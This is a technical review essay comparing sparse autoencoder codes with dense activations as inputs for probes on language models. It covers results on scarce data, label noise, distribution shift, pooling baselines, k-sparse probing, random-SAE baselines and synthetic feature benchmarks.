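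In the version that Tanveer and colleagues call a sparse encoder, empty patches skip the codebook and get a separate "blank" code, and all 32 entries stayed in use for patches with spikes. In the dense version, every patch goes through the codebook. It used only 25 entries for patches with spikes, and 13 of those were also used for blank patches. The sparse version also reconstructed the recordings better, with an average precision (a score for ranking true spikes above empty positions) of 0.0501 compared with 0.0358. Both codebooks were the same size, so the improvement did not come from a larger one.

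But the comparison changes several things at once, as Tanveer and colleagues point out. The dense version switches off two terms in the training loss that depend on blank patches having their own code. The score measures reconstruction, not how well a probe can decode a label. "Sparse" here means that empty patches bypass the codebook, not that few hidden units are active. The encoder could set the background aside because a simple rule identifies it as any patch without spikes. An SAE has no such rule, since the background for one label may be the signal for another.

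## Sparse autoencoder codes against dense activations in language models

Researchers who probe language models usually compare a wide SAE code with the narrower activation it came from, so when a probe does better on the code, the reason could be the extra units rather than sparsity. The result is easier to interpret when the probe does no better on the code, because sparsity and extra width together were not enough to improve it.

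Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 datasets with yes/no labels. The labels range from ones that are easy to determine from the text, such as whether a snippet of code is in Python, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another.

### Why scarce labels were the best chance

With plenty of balanced training data, a dense probe can learn to ignore the background, and the SAE's reconstruction error puts the code at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected the code to help little in ordinary conditions, and looked for an advantage where a good dense probe is hard to learn.

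The noise argument is strongest when labels are scarce. The probed activations, from Google's Gemma-2-9B, have 3,584 units. A researcher with ten examples from each of two classes has to estimate a weight for every unit from 20 texts, but with the SAE's code may only need to find the one unit that tracks the label.

Finding the right unit gets harder as the code gets wider. If units are independent, the largest difference between class averages that arises by chance is about 3.4 times the typical chance difference among 1,000 units, about 4.6 times among 131,000 and about 5 times among a million. Real SAE units are inactive on most inputs, so fewer of them are likely to be mistaken for the right one, but a probe trained on few labels still has more wrong units it could pick in a wider code.

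### Adding a probe to the toolkit

The main experiments used the activation of each text's last token at layer 20. To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues passed the training activations through a published SAE, ranked the units by how much their average activation differed between classes, and kept the top 16 or 128. They then fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those units. The codes had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million units.

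The five methods tested on the dense activations were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest-neighbor prediction, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method's settings were chosen from ten candidates using held-out training examples.

With so many probes, reporting the best test score would reward luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated someone who must choose a probe before seeing the test data. For a set of methods $P$, let $p^*(P)$ be the one with the best validation AUC. The value of adding SAE probes to the dense methods $P$ is then

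$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P \cup \{\text{SAE probes}\})\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big).$$

Kantamneni and colleagues call this the "quiver of arrows" test. If the researcher never picks an SAE probe in validation, $\Delta$ is zero. Suppose a dense probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The researcher picks the SAE probe, and $\Delta$ is 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02. Having more probes also makes it more likely that the researcher picks one because of a lucky validation score, which could put the larger set at a slight disadvantage. But they also compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

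### The results in each regime

Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with dense logistic regression when the training data was mislabeled or the test data was shifted, because the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples in those settings.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced training examples) | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
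| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of examples with the label, in 19 steps | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped, in 11 steps | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain at any level |
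| Covariate shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

Validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets in ordinary conditions and on up to 40 in the harder regimes, so SAE probes were used but brought no average gain. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets there. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that SAE probes sometimes win on single datasets, but that they could not build a toolkit with SAE probes that consistently beat one without them.

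The scarce-data result is weaker at the smallest sample sizes. With a handful of examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE probe. They could not use validation scores to tell good probes from bad ones, so the test came close to comparing a default SAE probe with a dense one. The SAE probe still brought no gain, but we can't tell from these sample sizes whether a researcher could have known when to use it.

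Two details from the setup bear more directly on sparsity. Among the published SAEs, those with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width hardly mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the least sparse SAE available at each width. And on almost every dataset, the probe improved as it was allowed more units, up to the maximum of 512, usually with no sharp jump. If each label had a unit of its own, the score would level off early. The code seems instead to spread most labels over many units, which removes much of the advantage that the noise argument predicts for scarce data. (They chose the SAEs and the number of units partly by average test scores, which if anything favored the SAE probes.)

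#### Random and systematic label errors

Flipping labels at random gave the code no advantage, but a dataset with real errors was more favorable. In CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not, one SAE unit fired on many ungrammatical sentences that had the label "grammatical". Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. By that standard, 25 percent of the original labels were wrong. (Human judges in earlier work had disagreed with 13 percent, so the models' votes probably contain errors too.)

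On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, a classifier using only this unit did considerably better than dense logistic regression, and an SAE probe with 128 units fell in between. This makes sense because a probe trained on systematically wrong labels learns the errors, while the unit was fixed before anyone supplied labels. But all three had about the same accuracy on the full set of voted labels, so the unit must have done worse than the other two on the sentences whose original labels were correct.

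#### Shifted test data

The eight shifted tests included texts translated into another language, altered names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of two standard language tasks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with training sentences in English and test sentences in French. The best SAE unit for the task had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the unit responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

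They also tested whether the probe relied on irrelevant units. A language model ranked the probe's eight units by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top unit raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a second task, but a third task needed all eight units. These gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift. The "living room" unit had apparently learned the English phrase rather than the concept, since in French it scored slightly below the 0.65 AUC of a unit described as detecting laboratory equipment.

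### Anthropic's more favorable result

Anthropic researchers had reported a more favorable result in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet to recognize harmful requests about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Bricken and colleagues tried two ways of turning a text into one list of numbers. They took either the code of the last token, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, or each unit's highest value anywhere in the text, which is called max-pooling. With max-pooling, SAE probes did as well as dense probes or slightly better on texts written by language models. On a dataset written by people, dense probes did slightly better in the larger model, and last-token probes did better than max-pooled ones in the smaller model. They suggest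 that max-pooling may overfit because it gives the probe about 100 times as many active units per text.

The largest gap appeared on test texts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90. This is the opposite of the "living room" result, though both tests involved translation. The SAE may have benefited from the extra biology text in its training data. More biology text improved the SAE probes on every dataset except the one written by people. This fits the noise argument, since an SAE can learn directions from unlabeled text on the right topic that a probe cannot learn from a few labels. But the evidence comes from only one topic.

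The study also examined the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce. Where the SAE code had done worse than the activation, adding the prediction of a probe trained on the error to the code closed the gap. Surprisingly, a probe on the error alone did about as well as one on the code or the activation. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this SAE made active units too weak, so traces of every concept remained in the error. The code's good performance does not show that it had separated the signal from the rest of the activation, since the error also contained a usable copy of that signal.

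#### Finding flaws in the training data

The SAE code was more clearly useful for examining what a probe had learned. Bricken and colleagues found a unit that fired on instructions about academic formatting and pushed the probe toward "harmless". They wrote three endings in that style and attached each to 300 harmful requests. Both the SAE probe and the dense probe classified nearly all of the 900 altered requests as harmless. Endings they derived from the dense probe's largest weights, such as thanking the reader in advance, caused far fewer misclassifications.

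Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. One SAE unit that fired mainly on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. They then ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. An SAE makes this kind of check easier, since public databases already hold descriptions of its units. It can also separate several cues that a dense probe combines into a single score. Both properties help the researcher without making the label easier for a probe to predict.

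### Summing and binarizing the whole code

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report better results for SAE codes on Gemma 2 models. Their tasks include detecting toxic text, unsafe instructions and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They sum each unit's values over all the tokens, then set the unit to 1 if the sum exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all the units achieved F1 scores above 0.8, often higher than those of a dense probe.

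But the dense probe used only the last token, while the SAE probe used the whole text, so the comparison changes both the representation and the number of tokens. The study has no dense probe on the summed activations, which could have separated these effects. Because a sum grows with the number of tokens, the thresholded code also contains some information about text length, which can be a strong clue to the class. On four of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, one SAE unit apparently separated the classes by length alone, with an AUC of at least 0.98.

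The main chart also makes the SAE codes look better by comparing each model's SAE scores with a single dense baseline, averaged over three models. Larger models scored higher, so including the related 2-billion-parameter model lowers the baseline for the two 9-billion-parameter models.

A closer match appears in the study's detailed results for toxic text in several languages, which pair SAE and dense probes at the same layer of the same model. These are F1 scores, averaged over languages:

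| Model and test texts | Layer 9, SAE / dense | Layer 20, SAE / dense | Layer 31, SAE / dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 0.759 / 0.772 | 0.794 / 0.792 | 0.766 / 0.765 |
| Gemma-2-9B, translated | 0.763 / 0.771 | 0.798 / 0.794 | 0.771 / 0.766 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, original | 0.754 / 0.755 | 0.784 / 0.770 | 0.751 / 0.755 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, translated | 0.761 / 0.761 | 0.778 / 0.776 | 0.753 / 0.747 |

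The SAE probe scores higher in seven of the twelve pairs, lower in four and the same in one. Its average lead is less than 0.001, even though it has access to the whole text. Elsewhere, Gallifant and colleagues report a much larger advantage on the same dataset, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for the SAE code and 0.80 to 0.85 for dense activations across different amounts of training data. That result would support the noise argument if it held against a dense probe with access to every token.

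### What a fair dense baseline looks like

Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the dense activations, which might seem like a matched comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the units of a dense activation are unlikely to mean anything individually, so their separate maxima mean little too. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a layer stores the amounts of two concepts, $z_1$ and $z_2$, as

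$$h = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2).$$

Max-pooling over tokens suits a code with meaningful units, so applying it to both representations puts the dense one at a disadvantage. For example, a dense representation might encode concept 1 as $(1, 1)$, concept 2 as $(1, -1)$, and the absence of both as $(0, 0)$. One text has concept 1 on its first token and concept 2 on its second, while another has concept 1 on its first token and nothing on its second. Max-pooling turns both texts into $(1, 1)$, so no probe on the pooled activations can tell which one contains concept 2. If the code has one unit per concept, max-pooling gives $(1, 1)$ for the first text and $(1, 0)$ for the second, and a probe can distinguish them.

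Kantamneni and colleagues built a dense probe that learns where to look. With $x_t$ as the activation of token $t$, its score is

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_r e^{x_r \cdot q}}.$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ predicts the label from the tokens with the most weight. This is a simple form of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different tokens. Rotating the activations together with $q$ and $v$ leaves every score unchanged, so the probe can work even if individual units aren't meaningful.

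When both sides had only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE code over the text, while the dense probe still saw one token, raised that to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when both sides could choose between pooled and last-token probes and the dense side could use attention. The study describes its sample as 60 datasets but lists scores for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those. With the new baseline, SAE wins fell by more than half, but the drop was only five datasets.

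The AUC scores for single datasets show where the gains came from. In this table, the SAE column gives the highest test score among six SAE probes, which flatters the SAE:

| Task | Dense, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| New York place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sad tweet | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Happy tweet | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
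| Text on digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Person is a journalist | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.935 |

On the first four tasks, the dense attention probe matches or exceeds an SAE probe that had looked much better than the last-token baseline. That baseline lacked evidence from earlier tokens, not sparsity. The SAE probe still does better on texts about digestive disease. Across the 46 datasets, the attention probe scored higher than the last-token dense probe on 18, lower on 21 and the same on seven, so a researcher needs validation data to choose between these two dense probes.

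The comparison now favors the dense probe in one respect, because it could learn which tokens to use, while the SAE probes had to use the last token, an average or a maximum. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention might improve both kinds of probe, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not report an attention probe on the SAE code. The four remaining wins may therefore understate what the code can do.

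They also tested binarizing the max-pooled code at Gallifant and colleagues' threshold of 1, which made the SAE probes worse. This only partly tests the earlier result, because a max-pooled unit must exceed 1 on a single token to pass the threshold, while in a sum many weaker values can add up to more than 1. They also kept 128 units, while Gallifant and colleagues used all of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. The unmatched dense baseline explains part of the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and different numbers of units.

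### Did the choice of layer or dictionary hold the code back?

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because dense probes did best there. Critics argue that this puts the SAE probes at a disadvantage. A model may represent a concept with a few clean directions at one layer and with many weak signals at another. A dense probe can combine the weak signals, but a probe limited to a few SAE units is much less able to. A fairer comparison would allow both kinds of probe to use any of several layers. The researchers accepted that their choice favors dense probes somewhat but said they would be surprised if it made a big difference.

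Gallifant and colleagues' scores for toxic text give that reply some support. The SAE probe led in all four comparisons at only one of the three layers, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer Kantamneni and colleagues used. Moving from layer 9 to layer 20 improved the SAE probe's average standing by about 0.01. Layer 20 did not put the code at a disadvantage on this task, though the best layer may differ for others.

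The objection that the SAE's dictionary may be poor is more serious, because results from a poor SAE reveal little about what a good sparse code could do. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that even if someone could recover the model's true concepts, they might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where the true concepts are known.

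### A different way to learn the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried classical dictionary learning on real activations. Given the current dictionary $W$, this method does a separate search for each activation $y$ to find the code $z$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|y - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

They ran it on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 units in the code, and on one layer of Pythia-70M, with 2,048. For each of eight text datasets, they trained a logistic probe on the code and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The average test accuracies were:

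| Model | Code solved for each input | Dense activation | SAE code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 95.62% | 94.63% |
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |

The new code has the highest average on both models, but it leads the dense activation by only 0.17 percentage points, or fewer than two additional correct answers per 1,000 test texts. On Pythia, the lead is about as large as the reported uncertainty in the dense score (±0.16). On Gemma, it is larger than the reported uncertainty (±0.06 for the code and ±0.04 for the dense activation), but those figures measure only variation between runs, not how the result would change with other datasets.

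The Gemma results for each dataset show how uneven the lead is. The differences are in percentage points, relative to the dense probe:

| Dataset | Code solved for each input | SAE code |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | +0.10 | −1.15 |
| Biographies, set 2 | +0.25 | −1.73 |
| Biographies, set 3 | +0.36 | −0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | +0.34 | −1.90 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | +0.17 | −1.35 |
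| Computer code | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| News | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| European Parliament texts | −0.07 | −0.44 |

Three of the eight datasets use the same collection of biographies, and two use Amazon reviews. A standard paired test on these differences gives a $p$-value of about 0.04 if all eight datasets are treated as independent. Averaging within each source leaves five differences, with a mean of 0.14 points and a $p$-value of about 0.24. This margin is too small and uneven to show that sparse coding makes labels easier to decode, but the results do suggest that a sparse code can keep nearly everything a linear probe needs for these tasks.

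The SAE's deficit is much better established. On Gemma, its code scores about one point below the dense activation, which means about 23 percent more errors, and it does worse on seven of the eight datasets. The other method avoids this loss with a code of the same width, so sparse coding in itself does not seem to cause it. On Pythia, the SAE ties with the dense activation. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)* reports an informal test in which sparse codes did consistently worse on movie reviews for the same model and a larger one, so results vary with the SAE and the task even on a small model.

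These experiments changed the dictionary and the encoder together, so the results on real activations cannot show which change helped. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, the improvement came mainly from the dictionary. They also did not compare the Gemma code, which is about seven times as wide as the activation, with a dense code of the same width.

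## Does finding a concept in a few units show real structure?

Defenders of sparse codes respond to the poor accuracy results by saying they never expected the code to beat a well-trained dense probe. They expect a concept spread over thousands of dense units to end up in a few units of the code, where a person can inspect it, name it and switch it off. They therefore judge a code by how few units a probe needs.

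### Counting units instead of errors

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the standard test, which trains k-sparse probes on language model neurons and varies $k$. A high score with one neuron means that neuron tracks the concept closely, while a score that climbs slowly as $k$ grows means the concept is spread across many neurons. Researchers later applied the same test to SAE codes.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences with controlled concepts. Each sentence was labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fitted k-sparse probes to the codes, and measured how strongly each probe's output correlated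 with the label.

The top-k SAE and the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences, gave the best trade-off between recovering concepts and using few units. With the same number of units, probes on either code recovered the concepts better than probes on the network's own neurons. For most of the SAE codes, the score began to level off at around 10 units, close to the score of a probe on the whole activation, while the neurons needed more units. The neurons did better in Pythia than in Gemma, perhaps because 10 units are a larger share of Pythia's 512 than of Gemma's 2,304.

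Defenders of sparse codes predict this kind of advantage. However, the standard SAEs, which use a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, did no better than neurons, and their results had not leveled off even at 10 to 50 units. These codes were hardly sparse: 41 to 50 percent of their units were active on an average input, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 percent for the top-k codes. So a wider code did not concentrate the concepts when about half of its units were active. The two designs also differ in how well they reconstruct the activation (on Gemma, the top-k SAE explained 78 percent of the variance and the ReLU SAE 99 percent), so sparsity may not fully explain the difference.

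The result also depends on how researchers pick the units. Mueller and colleagues compared the two best selection methods from Gurnee and colleagues' work. Choosing units by their weights in an L1-penalized probe worked better for very small $k$. Choosing them by the difference between class averages did about as well once $k$ reached somewhere between 5 and 10. A low score with one unit may therefore mean only that the researcher picked the wrong unit.

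Even for concepts as simple as past tense, the probes also used ten units rather than one. On Kantamneni and colleagues' more varied labels, scores kept rising as probes used more units, up to 512. The sparse codes concentrate concepts in fewer units than the neurons do, but they rarely give each concept its own unit.

### A lookup table is sparse too

Concentration may not show that the code has found the parts from which the network builds its activations. Gao and colleagues noted that an extremely wide code with one active unit can reconstruct everything. Such a code can give every activation in the dataset its own unit, whose direction in the dictionary is the activation itself. The L0 is then 1 and the reconstruction error is zero, but the code is only a numbered list of the inputs and reveals no structure in them.

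A k-sparse probe would expose a code that has one unit for each input. If 1,000 inputs have the label, the signal is spread over 1,000 units that each fire once, and none of them helps with a new input. A code with one unit for each combination of concept values is harder to detect. The four concepts in Mueller and colleagues' sentences have 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible combinations, so this code would have 48 units, with exactly one active per sentence. A linear probe on it would predict every label perfectly. The probe would need 12 units to detect science, because 12 of the 48 combinations include it, and 16 to detect positive sentiment. Those numbers are not far from the 10 or so units at which the scores leveled off.

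Better evidence against a table comes from another measurement in the same study. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of unit $i$ for predicting concept $j$. The *disentanglement* of a unit is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij},$$

with each unit's importances rescaled to add up to 1 and the logarithm scaled so that $D_i$ runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the unit helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. A unit that stands for "past, passive, science, positive" would help with all four concepts and score low. The SAE units scored high, so these codes were not tables of combinations.

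The difference between a table and a code with separate parts grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten independent yes/no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a table would spread each concept over 512 units, while a code with separate parts would need one unit per concept. Counting units is therefore a stricter test when many concepts vary at once, but Mueller and colleagues point out that most evaluations test one concept at a time.

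Even a unit that responds to one concept may also affect others, so it may not be a separate part of how the network uses that concept. When Mueller and colleagues increased the activation of the unit most correlated with a concept, other concepts in the network's output often changed too. The effect on the intended concept averaged 0.84 times the combined effect on the others for top-k SAEs on Pythia, and 0.29 times for ReLU SAEs.

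### Split and absorbed concepts

A low k-sparse score can also mislead, because a code may contain a concept in full and still give it no unit of its own. One cause is *splitting*, where several units each respond to some of the inputs that have the concept. Suppose a code splits a concept evenly over 10 units, each of which fires on a different tenth of the positive inputs and never on the negative ones. A probe that answers "yes" whenever one of its units fires would score as follows on a test set with equal classes:

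| Units allowed | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The code looks almost useless if a probe can use only one unit, but ten units predict the concept perfectly. Mueller and colleagues found signs of widespread splitting using a second score, *completeness*, which is high when a single unit provides most of the predictive power for a concept. Completeness was low for all the SAE designs, although probes on the full codes recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

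*Absorption* occurs when one concept is a special case of another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the example of golden retrievers, which are dogs, which are animals, and cite earlier work that found absorption in SAEs trained on such concepts. Suppose a layer represents "dog" as $(1, 0)$ and adds $(0, 1)$ for "golden retriever". A text about a golden retriever then has the activation $(1, 1)$, and an SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

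$$(1,\ 1) = 1\,(1,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (1,\ 1) = \sqrt2\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Both versions are exact. The one on the left needs two active units with a total magnitude of 2, while the one on the right needs one with a magnitude of about 1.41. A limit on the number of active units and an L1 penalty both favor the right-hand version. But in that version, the "dog" unit does not activate on texts about golden retrievers, because the "golden retriever" unit has absorbed its part of the activation.

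If a fifth of the texts about dogs are about golden retrievers, and the "dog" unit is inactive on those, a 1-sparse probe on that unit has a recall of at most 80 percent and an F1 of at most 0.89. Adding the golden retriever unit fixes this, but if "dog" is absorbed into 20 breed units, the probe may need 21 units. A linear probe on the dense activation needs only the first coordinate, which is 1 for every dog. In this case, training for sparsity produces fewer active units per input but more units per concept, which counts against the claim that sparse activity and concentrated concepts go together.

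### Trained units against random ones

A code with tens of thousands of units gives a k-sparse probe a lot to choose from. Some of those units might track a label reasonably well even if training had never arranged them to do so. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stay random and the encoder learns.
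- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that compute the units from the activation stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The SAEs were 32 times as wide as the activations, which gives 73,728 units for Gemma-2-2B, and trained on 500 million tokens. The probing tasks covered professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. These are the accuracies for one SAE design with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

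| SAE | Layer 12, 1 unit | Layer 12, 5 units | Layer 19, 1 unit | Layer 19, 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores. "Match" seems too strong to me, because in their table the best frozen version at layer 19 makes 77 percent more errors than the trained SAE when both probes use five units. In the paper's significance tests on single units, trained SAEs did better in 21 of 30 comparisons, even with only three runs each.

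Two of the baselines are also less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder the encoder still learns, so the units that the probe reads are trained units. The soft-frozen decoder has a similar problem, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room to move. If $w_0$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, then

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. For comparison, the best of 73,728 purely random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a soft-frozen direction being able to reach a given feature exactly is below one in $10^{315}$. That is correct, but a unit doesn't need an exact match to be useful to a probe.

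The frozen encoder is the cleanest control for probing. Its units are random weighted sums with a threshold, much like the random expansion in models of the fly's sense of smell. A single-unit probe on it achieves 62 percent of the trained SAE's margin over guessing at layer 12 and 73 percent at layer 19. Much of the single-unit margin therefore doesn't require a learned encoder, though a substantial part does. A raw accuracy of 0.72 is weak evidence of structure on its own, because random units reach 0.64.

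Random units do this well even though their best cosine with any one direction is only 0.09. One likely reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation were in 100 directions, the best of 73,728 random directions within that smaller space would have a cosine of about 0.4. Labels such as the language of a text also change many things about an activation at once, so a probe could detect them from many directions.

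Units from the soft-frozen SAEs were also about as easy to describe in words as units from trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues had one language model write a description of each unit and another use it to predict which texts would activate the unit. The predictions were right 88 percent of the time for soft-frozen units and 90 percent for trained ones. With the frozen encoder, prediction accuracy exceeded 70 percent for only about 30 percent of units. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own concepts, although fully random units are noticeably harder to label.

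### Artificial data with known features

In a real network, nobody knows the true concepts, so a random baseline can show only that a score is less impressive than it looks. With artificial data, researchers know the true concepts and can check whether an SAE's directions match them.

Korznikov and colleagues built 100-unit activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, a plain top-k SAE, found 99.9 percent of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The top-k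 SAE found 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is a hard test. The rule of thumb from compressed sensing, $k\ln(m/k)$, gives about 101 units for 20 active concepts out of 3,200, slightly more than the 100 available even before multiplying by a constant. But the top-k SAE's success in the easier version shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other designs learned different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

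Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has more room for its features and adds more realistic complications. Its layer of 768 units represents 16,384 true features, with an average of 34 active at a time. The same rule gives about 210 units for these numbers. Feature frequencies vary widely, some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Each activation is an exact weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant, which is the situation SAEs are designed for.

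They trained SAEs with 4,096 units on 200 million activations. To score an SAE, they matched each unit to the true feature with the most similar direction and counted the feature as detected whenever the unit was above zero. The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which also has to reconstruct the activation from only its first 128 units, its first 512 and so on. This encourages it to put general features first. It reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the dense activations, trained separately for each of the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974.

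The gap has several causes, some unrelated to sparsity. The dense probes learned from labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a threshold for each one to maximize its F1 on validation data. The SAE learned without labels, and its units used a threshold of zero. A 1-sparse probe trained on the same code could at least have adjusted that threshold. The sets of features may also differ, because an SAE's units can match features outside the 4,096 most common.

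The SAE's width also matters. With a quarter as many units as there are features, the SAE can reduce its squared error by mixing several related features in one unit, a failure known as hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they argue that an SAE for a real language model always has fewer units than the model has features. Their result describes SAEs with too few units, and other sparse codes can do better. The list of true feature amounts, for example, is a sparse code in which one unit detects each feature perfectly.

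The dense result counts against the overlap argument, at least for common features. This layer stores about 21 features per unit in superposition, yet trained linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features individually, with a mean AUC of 0.9999.

The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning good features. In one design, the *matching pursuit* SAE, the encoder picks units one at a time, choosing the direction that best fits the activation, subtracting that part, and repeating on what remains. Given a good dictionary, this search should help when directions overlap. This SAE gave the best reconstructions of all the designs, but its units were poor detectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its match to the true features got worse. They conclude that the more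 flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features. This is a milder version of the lookup table, in which a code with few active units reconstructs the activation well from the wrong parts.

### Do the same units return in another run?

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still train two SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and compare their units. A unit that appears in only one SAE is probably partly due to chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts a unit as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some unit in the other SAE.

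In the five models with the strongest effect, the most important units were less reproducible than units chosen at random, the opposite of what one would expect. The paper measures a unit's importance by how much worse the language model predicts text when that unit is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. Depending on the model, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important units had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random units.

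The cause was *massive activations*, extremely large values that language models produce in a few units on a few tokens. They are so large that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers studied. A top-k SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Call it $(1, 0)$. One unit aligned with it is enough, but so are two tilted units:

$$(1,\ 0) = 0.83\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 0.83\,(0.6,\ -0.8).$$

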